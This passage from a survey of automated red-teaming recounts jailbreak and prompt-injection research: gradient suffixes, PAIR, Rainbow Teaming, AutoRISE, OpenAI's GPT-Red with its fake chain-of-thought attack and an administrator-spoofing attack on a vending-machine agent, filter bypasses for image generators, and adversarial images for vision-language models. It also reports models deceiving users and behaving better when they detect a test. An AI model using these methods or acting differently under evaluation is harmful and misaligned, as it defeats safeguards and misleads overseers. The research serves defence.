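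One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models. In one run, though, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even as the loss kept decreasing, because the suffix had begun to fit quirks of the models it was built on.

### PAIR: revising after each refusal

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and its search requires access to the model's weights. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, automated the way people jailbreak chatbots by hand. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), searches over whole prompts in ordinary language. A judge model scores the replies, and an attacker model proposes the next prompt.

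The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If not, the attacker gets the prompt, the answer and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what went wrong, and tries again. For the pancake recipe, it might first claim to be a food historian. If the target replies that it can discuss the history of pancakes but not how to make them, the attacker might next ask for a short story set in a bakery. The attacker has access to all its earlier attempts, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

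Chao and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests. For each request, they ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, each lasting at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries.

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | 56 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 14 |
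| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

GCG used about 256,000 queries per request in the same study and jailbroke Vicuna 56% of the time. Comparing query counts is a little unfair to GCG, because its queries are quick runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, but every query to a commercial service costs money and may attract attention. PAIR's prompts also transferred better. Those built on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes. This GPT-4 was newer than the one Zou and colleagues had attacked.

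The success rates are probably too low. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that rarely raised false alarms, but in a test on 100 answers it missed 47% of those that a majority of human reviewers called jailbreaks. Results also depend heavily on how a test is set up. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was 2% in this study and 56% in Zou and colleagues' own test on single requests, which used different requests, judging methods and settings.

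### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

The "invisible" questions were an early example of a problem with every attacker trained only to succeed, which is that training gives it no reason to vary its attacks. Suppose an attacker can use ten kinds of attack, one that works 60% of the time and nine that work 50% of the time. If it uses all ten equally, it succeeds 51% of the time. If it uses only the best one, it succeeds 60% of the time, so training pushes it to use that one every time. Even if all ten worked equally well, variety would not raise its success rate, and training would reinforce whichever attack it found first.

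This result is good enough for a criminal, who needs only one working attack, but not for a red team, which wants to know about all ten. It is also bad for a developer who wants to train the target on the attacks, because the target learns little more from a thousand versions of the same trick than from one.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the goal. Earlier training already included a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from ordinary text. They added two more terms:

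reward = harmfulness of the reply − β × drift + randomness bonus + novelty bonus

The randomness bonus alone is not enough, because an attacker could keep choosing at random among a few old attacks. The novelty bonus shrinks as a new prompt gets closer to any earlier one in wording or meaning. With these bonuses, an attacker built on a small GPT-2 model found at least as many prompts that drew toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the prompts were more varied.

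*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead builds variety into the space it searches, a grid with ten kinds of harm along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, the program takes a prompt from one cell and picks another cell, preferring those where it has had little success. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the program discards the rewrite if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the rewrite replaces the prompt already in that cell if it draws a more harmful reply from the target.

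After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on two small Llama models, and 98% worked on Vicuna and Mistral 7B. The method did worse when it didn't move prompts between cells and instead started each one from scratch or improved it only within its own cell. This is presumably because a trick that works for one kind of harm often needs little change to work for another. The judge compares two replies instead of giving each a score. With a fixed scale, several prompts can reach the maximum and leave the search with nothing to improve.

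The grid guarantees variety only along the dimensions its designers thought of. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model write thousands of specific aims for the attacker, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise. The attacker then made several attempts at each aim, and training rewarded it for using a different style each time. To measure style separately, the researchers removed the part of each prompt's embedding that reflected its aim, using the same kind of projection that Arditi and colleagues used to remove refusal.

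They multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. An attack that scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for novelty then gets a reward of 0.10, and one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.25. If the scores were added, the first attack would get the higher reward, 1.1 compared with 1.0, and the attacker would have little reason to try anything new.

Beutel and colleagues compared the methods in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean that the prompts were less alike.

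| Training | Attack success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated aims, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated aims, several attempts, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates that make the new method look like the best compromise come from a general filter for unsafe text. When the judge assessed whether the attacker had achieved its specific aim, the last method succeeded only 3% of the time, and the version with one attempt 15%. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy the filter without following their instructions. The curiosity results also varied widely between training runs, so their average is a rough guide at best. A second experiment tested prompt injection, where no general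 filter could determine whether an attack had worked. Success was therefore measured only by the specific aim, and the same method succeeded 35% of the time.

Specific aims also make an attacker easier to direct. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with only 8 billion parameters on some aims and tested it on others. It also improved on the aims it hadn't been trained on, although it began as an ordinary model with safety training.

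Another approach searches over combinations of requests and tactics that people have already collected. With about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics, there are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, trained a tiny network to predict which combinations would work. The combinations it chose succeeded in 45% of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, compared with 9% for random combinations and 16% for a setting that explored more. To limit repetition, the program never reused a combination that had worked.

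### AutoRISE: searching over attack programs

In all these methods, people write the search program and the computer runs it. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) instead searches for the program itself. Its search space is every Python program that could generate jailbreak prompts, and a coding agent, Claude Code, searches it by editing the program.

In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the last one, writes down a guess about why it went well or badly, and changes the code. The new program then gets five minutes to attack the targets. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply, and the cycle gets a score:

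S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harms covered + targets broken)

If the score goes up, the change stays. Otherwise the system restores the old version.

The researchers tested how much the freedom to write code helps by running three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. One could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each of nine starting techniques. Another could also add new prompt templates. The third could change anything in the program. Their average success rates over the last 13 cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. The unrestricted agent wrote eight new prompt builders, most of which disguised requests as institutional documents. It also changed the program to match the disguise to the kind of harm.

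The best single cycles of the second and third agents were nearly equal, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of writing code was that the third agent kept finding new attacks after templates had begun to repeat. This is useful for a red team, but one experiment on one target can't show how general the benefit is.

The judges first needed a better rubric. When they used one from earlier work, people agreed with only 66.5% of their "harmful" labels, because the judges also applied the label to replies that discussed the topic without helping. A new rubric raised this to 91.3%. An error like this is worse in a search than in an ordinary test, since the agent would have used its cycles to find more replies that the judges wrongly labeled harmful.

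AutoRISE produced two sets of 200 prompts in about 15 hours, for $116. One set had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than the best existing collection of jailbreaks on models that AutoRISE had not attacked during the search. Some of that lead may be due to the set's novelty, because developers have had time to train their models against the older collections.

### GPT-Red: an attacker trained at full scale

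In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. They call this the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red focuses on prompt injection.

GPT-Red learns through self-play against other models that defend themselves. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as answering a question from search results. GPT-Red can alter one part of it, such as a single result, and has an aim, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. It can draft an attack, try it on the defender, study what happened and revise the draft before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject anything a real attacker could not have done, such as changing how the search tool works. Both models learn from rewards. GPT-Red gets one if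 the attack succeeds, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes its task.

Early versions of the attacker faced only one defender and settled on a narrow set of attacks, as expected when an attacker is rewarded for success. The researchers then used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weakness. Tseng and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy for Go programs.

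For the same number of queries, an attacker model that could learn from each failure beat one that made independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. By contrast, Chao and colleagues found in 2023 that many short searches worked better than a few long ones. The results may differ because newer models are better at learning from a long series of failures.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rerunning a 2025 competition in which human testers had attacked AI agents. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. GPT-Red's special training does not explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could test its drafts. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace,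 Choquette-Choo and colleagues caution that people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by making its message look like it came from an administrator.

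### A new kind of attack, and its effect on GPT-5.6

During training, an early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The attack plants text that looks like the target's own reasoning and already contains the conclusion the attacker wants. The target then continues from that conclusion as if it had worked it out itself. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, and this attack appeared only after the defenders had learned to resist them.

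MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that an outside team had also described an attack very similar to GPT-Red's, in its winning entry to a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the team first wrote about theirs, and has since acknowledged the team's work in its paper.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. The attack success rates below come from OpenAI's paper and announcement, except those in the last row, which OpenAI gave to MIT Technology Review.

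| Attack | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain of thought | above 95% (GPT-5.1) | below 10% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in the user's own message | – | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the scenarios of the 2025 competition | 84% of scenarios (GPT-5.1) | below 4% of attempts |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | above 90% (GPT-5) | below 23% |

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not simply refuse more often.

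The improvement is large, but its size depends heavily on the test. The researchers also held back the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and some whole types of task, including agentic coding, from GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests. Grading errors may explain part of the shortfall, but these tests are probably a better guide to how the model would handle new attacks than the 0.05% figure, which measures resistance to the kind of attack it had trained on.

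GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. As with KataGo's defences, the harder test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers and defenders in turn, which would test each new model this way.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that take several messages, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. MIT Technology Review describes it as poor at back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers handle easily. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these attacks and asks for every variation.

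OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red private, and one of its researchers told the magazine that others could not easily train such an attacker. That is probably true at GPT-Red's scale, but AutoRISE needed no training and cost $116, so other people can still automate attacks without access to GPT-Red.

### Automated auditors and models that notice a test

The searches described so far look for ways an attacker can misuse a model. A program can also search for situations in which the model misbehaves on its own, for example by deceiving its user or cheating on a task. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for this kind of search, in October 2025. An auditor model invents a situation and simulates everything the target model encounters in it, including the user and the results of tool calls. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for misconduct. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the space is the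 set of possible situations, the goal is a high misconduct score, and the operation is the auditor's next action.

Petri's first tests covered 14 models and found deception and unprompted whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to test Sonnet 4.5.

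An audit is meant to show how a model behaves when it treats the situation as real, so it will underestimate the risk if the model detects the test and behaves better. Invented company files and tool results often contain inconsistencies that could reveal the test. Jailbreaking doesn't have this problem, because harmful output counts as a successful jailbreak even if the model detected the test.

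Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the situations more realistic. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme went further and gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. They measured realism with a win rate, apparently the share of comparisons in which a judge finds the simulated transcript more realistic than a genuine one. In audits for cheating on tasks, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This suggests that the crude simulations had not hidden much cheating. However, a judge could still usually tell the improved simulations from real use, and perhaps the target could too.

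*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applies search to the auditor's moves. Before each turn, the system drafts several versions of the next move, criticises and revises them, and picks the best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, this raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26%, and the target said less often that it might be in a test. A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so this is only indirect evidence that the target noticed less often.

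Another way to avoid invented details is to start with a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins each audit with a public transcript of ordinary coding work, then lets the auditor take over. This gives the target a real history, though the auditor still has to invent what comes next.

An audit can also overstate misconduct, because an auditor that pushes hard for it may draw out behaviour that would rarely occur in normal use. Some newer tools have the auditor observe instead of provoke. This problem matters more now that researchers use Petri, originally meant for finding examples of misconduct, to estimate how often a model misbehaves. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the results can change with the auditor's background material. Two teams could therefore audit the same model with the same tool and report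 different rates of misconduct.

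## Attacks through images, sound and video (from 2022)

Attackers try to make image generators produce pictures that the developer meant to prevent. When they attack a chatbot that accepts images, they usually use a picture to get it to write forbidden text.

### Where developers filter an image generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into an embedding, which guides these steps. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

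Developers can try to stop a forbidden image before, during or after generation. A prompt filter blocks listed words or uses a classifier to judge the request. Inside the generator, developers either steer the model away from a concept during generation or fine-tune its weights to remove the concept, according to *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023). An output filter checks the finished image before the user gets it. A prompt filter takes the least compute because it acts before generation starts, but the prompt doesn't always indicate what the image will show.

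### What Stable Diffusion's filter looked for

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, with an output filter but no documentation for it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operated. The filter computed the CLIP embedding of each finished picture and compared it with 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. It measured closeness by cosine similarity,

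cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

If an image's similarity to any of the 17 concepts passed that concept's threshold, the user got a black square. A match with any of three other concepts lowered the thresholds, making the filter stricter.

The code contained the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through CLIP until the embeddings matched, the way an attacker recovers a weak password from its stored hash. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 were sexual. The filter ignored violence and gore, so users could generate such pictures without having to bypass it. The three further concepts described children, but they only tightened the check for sexual content, so violent pictures of children passed. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content, but this also left anyone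 building an app on Stable Diffusion with no easy way to learn that violence was unfiltered.

Sexual pictures could also pass the filter if the prompt asked for enough other things, which Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution. Suppose a filter blocks pictures whose embeddings have a similarity to "cat" above 0.6. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a picture's embedding is the sum of one vector for each thing in it, all of equal length and at right angles to each other. A picture of a cat alone then has a similarity of 1 to "cat". With k other things in the picture, the similarity is 1/√(k + 1), which is 0.71 with a sofa and 0.58 with a sofa and a window. The last picture passes, although the cat is as visible as before. Real embeddings don't combine this neatly, but one diluted prompt got past the actual filter about half the time. Rando and colleagues suggested cutting each picture into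 parts and checking them separately.

The filter also raised false alarms. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. This was because CLIP happened to place the pictures of Trump near a forbidden concept.

### A program that makes up words

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for prompts that get past a filter. The program needs only black-box access to the generator. It replaces the sensitive words in a blocked prompt with made-up ones, using reinforcement learning to assemble them from pieces in CLIP's vocabulary. Each time the filter blocks an attempt, the program gets a small penalty that grows as the search goes on. When a picture gets through, the reward is the picture's similarity to the original prompt, since an attacker has no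 use for a prompt that passes the filter but produces a different picture.

As a harmless demonstration, the researchers added a filter to DALL·E 2 that blocked cats and dogs. When they replaced the animals' names with nonsense strings, DALL·E 2 still drew the animals. This works because an encoder gives every string an embedding, even nonsense, and some nonsense strings have embeddings close to that of "cat".

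| Filter | What it checks | New prompts that got through | Reused prompts that got through | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 79% | 100% | 20 |
| Image classifier | Picture | 100% | 72% | 17 |
| Classifier of CLIP embeddings | Picture | 100% | 70% | 22 |
| Cat and dog classifier | Picture | 99% | 59% | 17 |
| Stable Diffusion's own | Picture, against stored concepts | 100% | 69% | 10 |
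| DALL·E 2's own | Unpublished | 57% | 100% | 24 |

Reused prompts did worse against image filters than against text filters, because the generator starts from new noise each time and produces a different picture for the filter to check. A prompt that has passed a text filter once will pass it again. Every reused prompt passed DALL·E 2's filter, which suggests that the filter worked mainly on text.

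The text classifier was the hardest of the six Stable Diffusion filters to get past. It had 67 million parameters and the others had at most 2.3 million, so Yang and colleagues conclude that larger filters are more robust. That may be true, but the test included only one large filter, so that filter's design could explain the result equally well.

A filter could check the prompt's embedding instead of its words. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) lists one such defence, GuardT2I. It should be more likely than a word filter to catch made-up words, which work only because their embeddings resemble those of forbidden ones. It would probably have more trouble with the DACA attack, which uses a language model to split a forbidden scene into harmless descriptions of its separate elements (*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, 2024).

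### Harmless-looking prompts with harmful results

People can also get a harmful picture from a prompt that looks innocent. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) ran a public contest to collect such prompts. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried prompts on DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. Five professional raters judged each pair. Contestants earned points for each rater who judged the prompt safe but the picture unsafe, and the organisers multiplied the total by a score for creativity. The creativity score gave contestants a reason not to repeat themselves, but one contestant supplied more than a third of the submissions.

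Many prompts relied on things that look alike, such as ketchup and blood. Others used negation, which the generators tended to ignore. For example, a request for a slightly stubbed toe with "nothing gory" produced a bloody picture. Some used phrases that are innocent in one culture but not in another.

Quaye and colleagues ran the submissions through safety classifiers and compared the results with the raters' verdicts. The text classifiers caught 31% of the prompts that people considered unsafe, while the image classifiers caught 86% of the unsafe pictures. In about 28% of submissions, both people and classifiers rated the prompt safe, but people judged the picture unsafe. No prompt filter could stop these pictures without also refusing innocent requests, so the developer would have to check the picture or change the generator. Contestants had selected their prompts for their bad results,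 so the percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary prompts go wrong.

The raters and contestants disagreed most about bias. Contestants labelled 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters applied that label to only 3. For sexually explicit pictures, the numbers were 821 and 769. A red team that counted only majority verdicts would therefore have thrown out nearly every report of bias. Quaye and colleagues suspect that what people see as a stereotype depends on their background, and note that their 14 raters were probably less varied than the contestants.

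Newer generators also edit pictures and make video, so filters have more to check. An instruction to make the red paint look wetter is harmless if the picture shows a fence, but perhaps not if it shows a person lying on the ground, so the filter has to check the words and the picture together. In a video, the harm may lie in the order of events. A filter that checks single frames might pass each ingredient and step but miss that the whole clip teaches a forbidden recipe.

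### How a language model takes in a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts pictures as well as text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder such as CLIP turns the picture into an embedding. A projection network then converts the embedding into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, and these go into the input sequence alongside the user's words.

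Image input removes the obstacle that HotFlip and GCG had to work around, because the vectors from a picture do not have to match any real word. An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient back through the encoder to the pixels, change each one slightly and repeat, and the result is still a picture that anyone can upload.

An attacker also has far more possible images than sentences to search through. In MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 positions in the input sequence. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that filling those 32 positions with words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10¹²⁸ combinations, while the image's pixels allow about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷.

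Carlini and colleagues first tried to make three language models produce particular toxic words through text, using two existing search methods that controlled 30 tokens. The better method succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the only one of the three with safety training. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the methods were weak, the researchers tested the methods on GPT-2 problems they had already solved by brute force. The better method solved only 11% of them, so its low success rate on Vicuna was little evidence that Vicuna was robust. The researchers then attacked four open vision-language models through images and succeeded every time, within 500 gradient steps. They predicted that better text searches would also work, and the text search GCG soon succeeded.

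### One picture for many requests

Qi, Huang and colleagues looked for a single picture that would make a model comply with any harmful request. They collected 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to y₆₆, and searched for the picture x that would

minimise −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x) − … − log P(y₆₆ | x)

They then gave MiniGPT-4 the picture with each of 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers per instruction, and judged the answers by hand. In the version with small changes, each colour value changed by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

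| Input alongside the instruction | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Picture with small changes | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Picture with unlimited changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Searched-for text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Although the 66 sentences were all insults, the picture also made the model more likely to explain crimes. Its effect resembles fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, except that the attacker changes the input instead of the weights. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with half of the violent requests even with an ordinary picture.

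The text attack was weaker and took about 12 times as much computation. But it used AutoPrompt, which GCG later outperformed by a wide margin, so the advantage of images is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Qi, Huang and colleagues warned that better text searches might narrow the gap.

They also tried cleaning the pictures by adding noise and having Stable Diffusion redraw them. In a separate test of toxic writing, one altered picture made 67% of MiniGPT-4's outputs toxic. Cleaning cut this to 30–39%, about the same as with an ordinary picture. Cleaning worked less well on the picture with the smallest changes, where two of three noise levels lowered the figure only from 54% to 48% or 50%. An attacker who knows about the cleaning could also search for changes that survive it.

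### Text placed in a picture

A simpler attack, FigStep, needs no gradients. The attacker writes the forbidden topic into a picture as the heading of an unfinished list, then types only a request to complete the list. In the pancake example, the word "pancakes" would appear only in the picture, so a classifier that reads only typed text would have nothing to block.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, compared FigStep with plain typed requests on a benchmark of harmful questions. Across five open models, FigStep succeeded 67% of the time on average and plain requests 41%, but the effect varied widely between models. FigStep raised the success rate from 46% to 88% on GLM-4.1V, a Chinese model, but lowered it from 80% to 48% on LLaVA, perhaps because LLaVA was poor at reading the lists. FigStep needs a new picture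 for every request, but making one takes little effort. Attackers can also use on-screen text to give instructions to an agent, which the next section covers.

### Why adversarial pictures rarely transferred

Most commercial models offer only black-box access, so a picture built with gradients threatens them only if it transfers from another model. Qi, Huang and colleagues found some transfer among three open models. A picture built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34% to 58% on a model that shared its language model, and from 9% to 18% on one that did not. However, getting a model to write toxic text is easier than getting useful help with a harmful request.

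Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images built to jailbreak one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models. The images always jailbroke the model they were built against but almost never jailbroke another. Sharing a vision encoder or a language model made no difference. Building one image against eight models took about as many steps as building one against a single model. That image jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

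Attack images made for one model transferred to another only when the two were nearly identical. When two models had identical starting weights and one had some extra training data, the score for harmful and helpful answers on the model that was not attacked rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the model attacked directly. The effect also faded as the same model was trained further. Attacking eight very similar models together produced an image that worked almost fully on a ninth. Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to get broader transfer and mostly failed, but they did not claim it was impossible.

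Their result was surprising because GCG's text suffixes transfer, and so do altered photographs between ordinary image classifiers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on where the attack enters. Suppose one model turns an input x into internal numbers φ(x) and gives the output w · φ(x). Another model stores the same numbers in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The two always give the same output, so any change to x affects them equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the internal numbers, the output changes by

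w · δ in the original model, and w · (Qδ) in the rotated one

For example, if w = (1, 0), δ = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, these changes are 1 and 0. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the attack on the rotated model has on average about √(2/(πH)) of its original strength, or 1.2% when H is 4,096. It is also as likely to push the output toward the attacker's goal as away from it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture reaches a language model much as a change δ to its internal numbers does, as a set of vectors that each model has learned to use in its own way, whereas all models read the same text. To support this, they attacked ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels that fooled one classifier also fooled others, but changes to the internal numbers mostly did not. They also built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language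 models. Some suffixes worked on every request to a model outside the pair, while others never worked.

The explanation leaves a puzzle, because pixels are also common to all the models. Later attacks suggest that it matters what the pixels depict.

### Pictures that do transfer

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered pictures so that commercial models would describe them as if they showed something else. They noticed that failed alterations looked like uniform noise, with no recognisable detail. At each step, their method crops a random part of the picture, enlarges it, and moves its embedding closer to that of the target picture in three versions of CLIP, which builds up details of the target. It fooled GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 more than 90% of the time. The altered pictures are adversarial examples, not jailbreaks, because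 the models made a mistake but broke no rule.

Cui and colleagues applied a similar idea to jailbreaks. They built one picture on Qwen2-VL, a small open model, and randomly shifted, rotated and resized it during the search so that it could not depend on exact pixels. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and aimed for answers with the right meaning instead of one fixed wording. Shapes resembling letters appeared in the picture. They think these shapes transfer between models because developers train most vision-language models to read text in images. If so, the attack works partly because different models interpret the shapes in the same way.

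The attack also changes the typed message, telling the model to list steps and begin with a set phrase. The fairest comparison therefore keeps that message and removes only the picture. On one benchmark, four models not used in the search complied with 25% of requests without the picture and 58% with it. On GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer than Qwen2-VL, the picture raised compliance from 2% to 30%. The picture made little difference on LLaVA, because the message alone worked 91% of the time.

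Three small or older commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, complied with 32% of a milder set of requests under the attack and 20% without it. Some of that gain may come from the message rather than the picture. Cui and colleagues also found that transfer generally weakened as the target model grew larger and strengthened as the model used for the search improved. Pictures can therefore transfer between unrelated models, but these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

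### Whether safety training carries over

Safety training on text helps when the picture is an ordinary one. Qi, Huang and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2 Chat, which had much stronger safety training than Vicuna. With an ordinary picture, 9% of its outputs in the toxicity test were toxic, compared with about 34% for the models built on Vicuna. But a picture designed to attack the model raised its rate to 52%. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that pictures could be optimized to jailbreak models in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training.

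Mismatched generalisation, one of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed for jailbreaks, probably explains much of this. When developers add vision to a language model, it can read pictures, but the refusals it learned from contain only text. The developers of MiniGPT-4 left the language model's weights unchanged when they added the encoder, so it was never trained to refuse requests in pictures. An altered picture can also produce vectors unlike those of any word or normal photograph. And if safety training has mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer, the picture only has to change those. Developers can add pictures to safety training. They can also use a classifier to check the model's written answer, which works the same way whatever medium the request came in.

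The risk in a voice assistant depends on how it handles sound. Some assistants transcribe speech and give the language model only the text. The model's safety training then applies to the words it receives, but an attacker can target the transcriber, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2018. Other models turn sound directly into vectors, so an attacker with white-box access could use gradients to alter the recording, as with a picture. These models also receive accents, whispers and background noise, which text-only safety training doesn't include. Qi, Huang and colleagues expected similar attacks through sound and through the laser sensors that some vehicles use. A later section covers attacks that repeat a request with random variations in speech, text or pictures.

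Robots add a further difficulty because the model's output is a movement. "Turn on the hob" is a safe instruction unless a tea towel is lying on it, so a filter that checks only the words will miss the danger. Testers have to vary the scene as well as the instruction, which is slow on a real robot and may break it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses image editing to look for conditions in which a robot's control policy would fail, without damaging the robot. Some trials on a real robot are still needed because editing the camera's image does not reproduce a slippery handle or a heavy pan.

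## Instructions hidden in the data that agents read (from 2022)

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. To do its work, it has to read text that strangers wrote, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent.

The attack predates most agents. In September 2022, people found that they could derail a translation tool built on GPT-3 by typing an order to ignore its directions. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Later that year, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed that such orders could give a model a new goal or make it reveal its standing instructions. In these cases, the tool's users typed the orders themselves.

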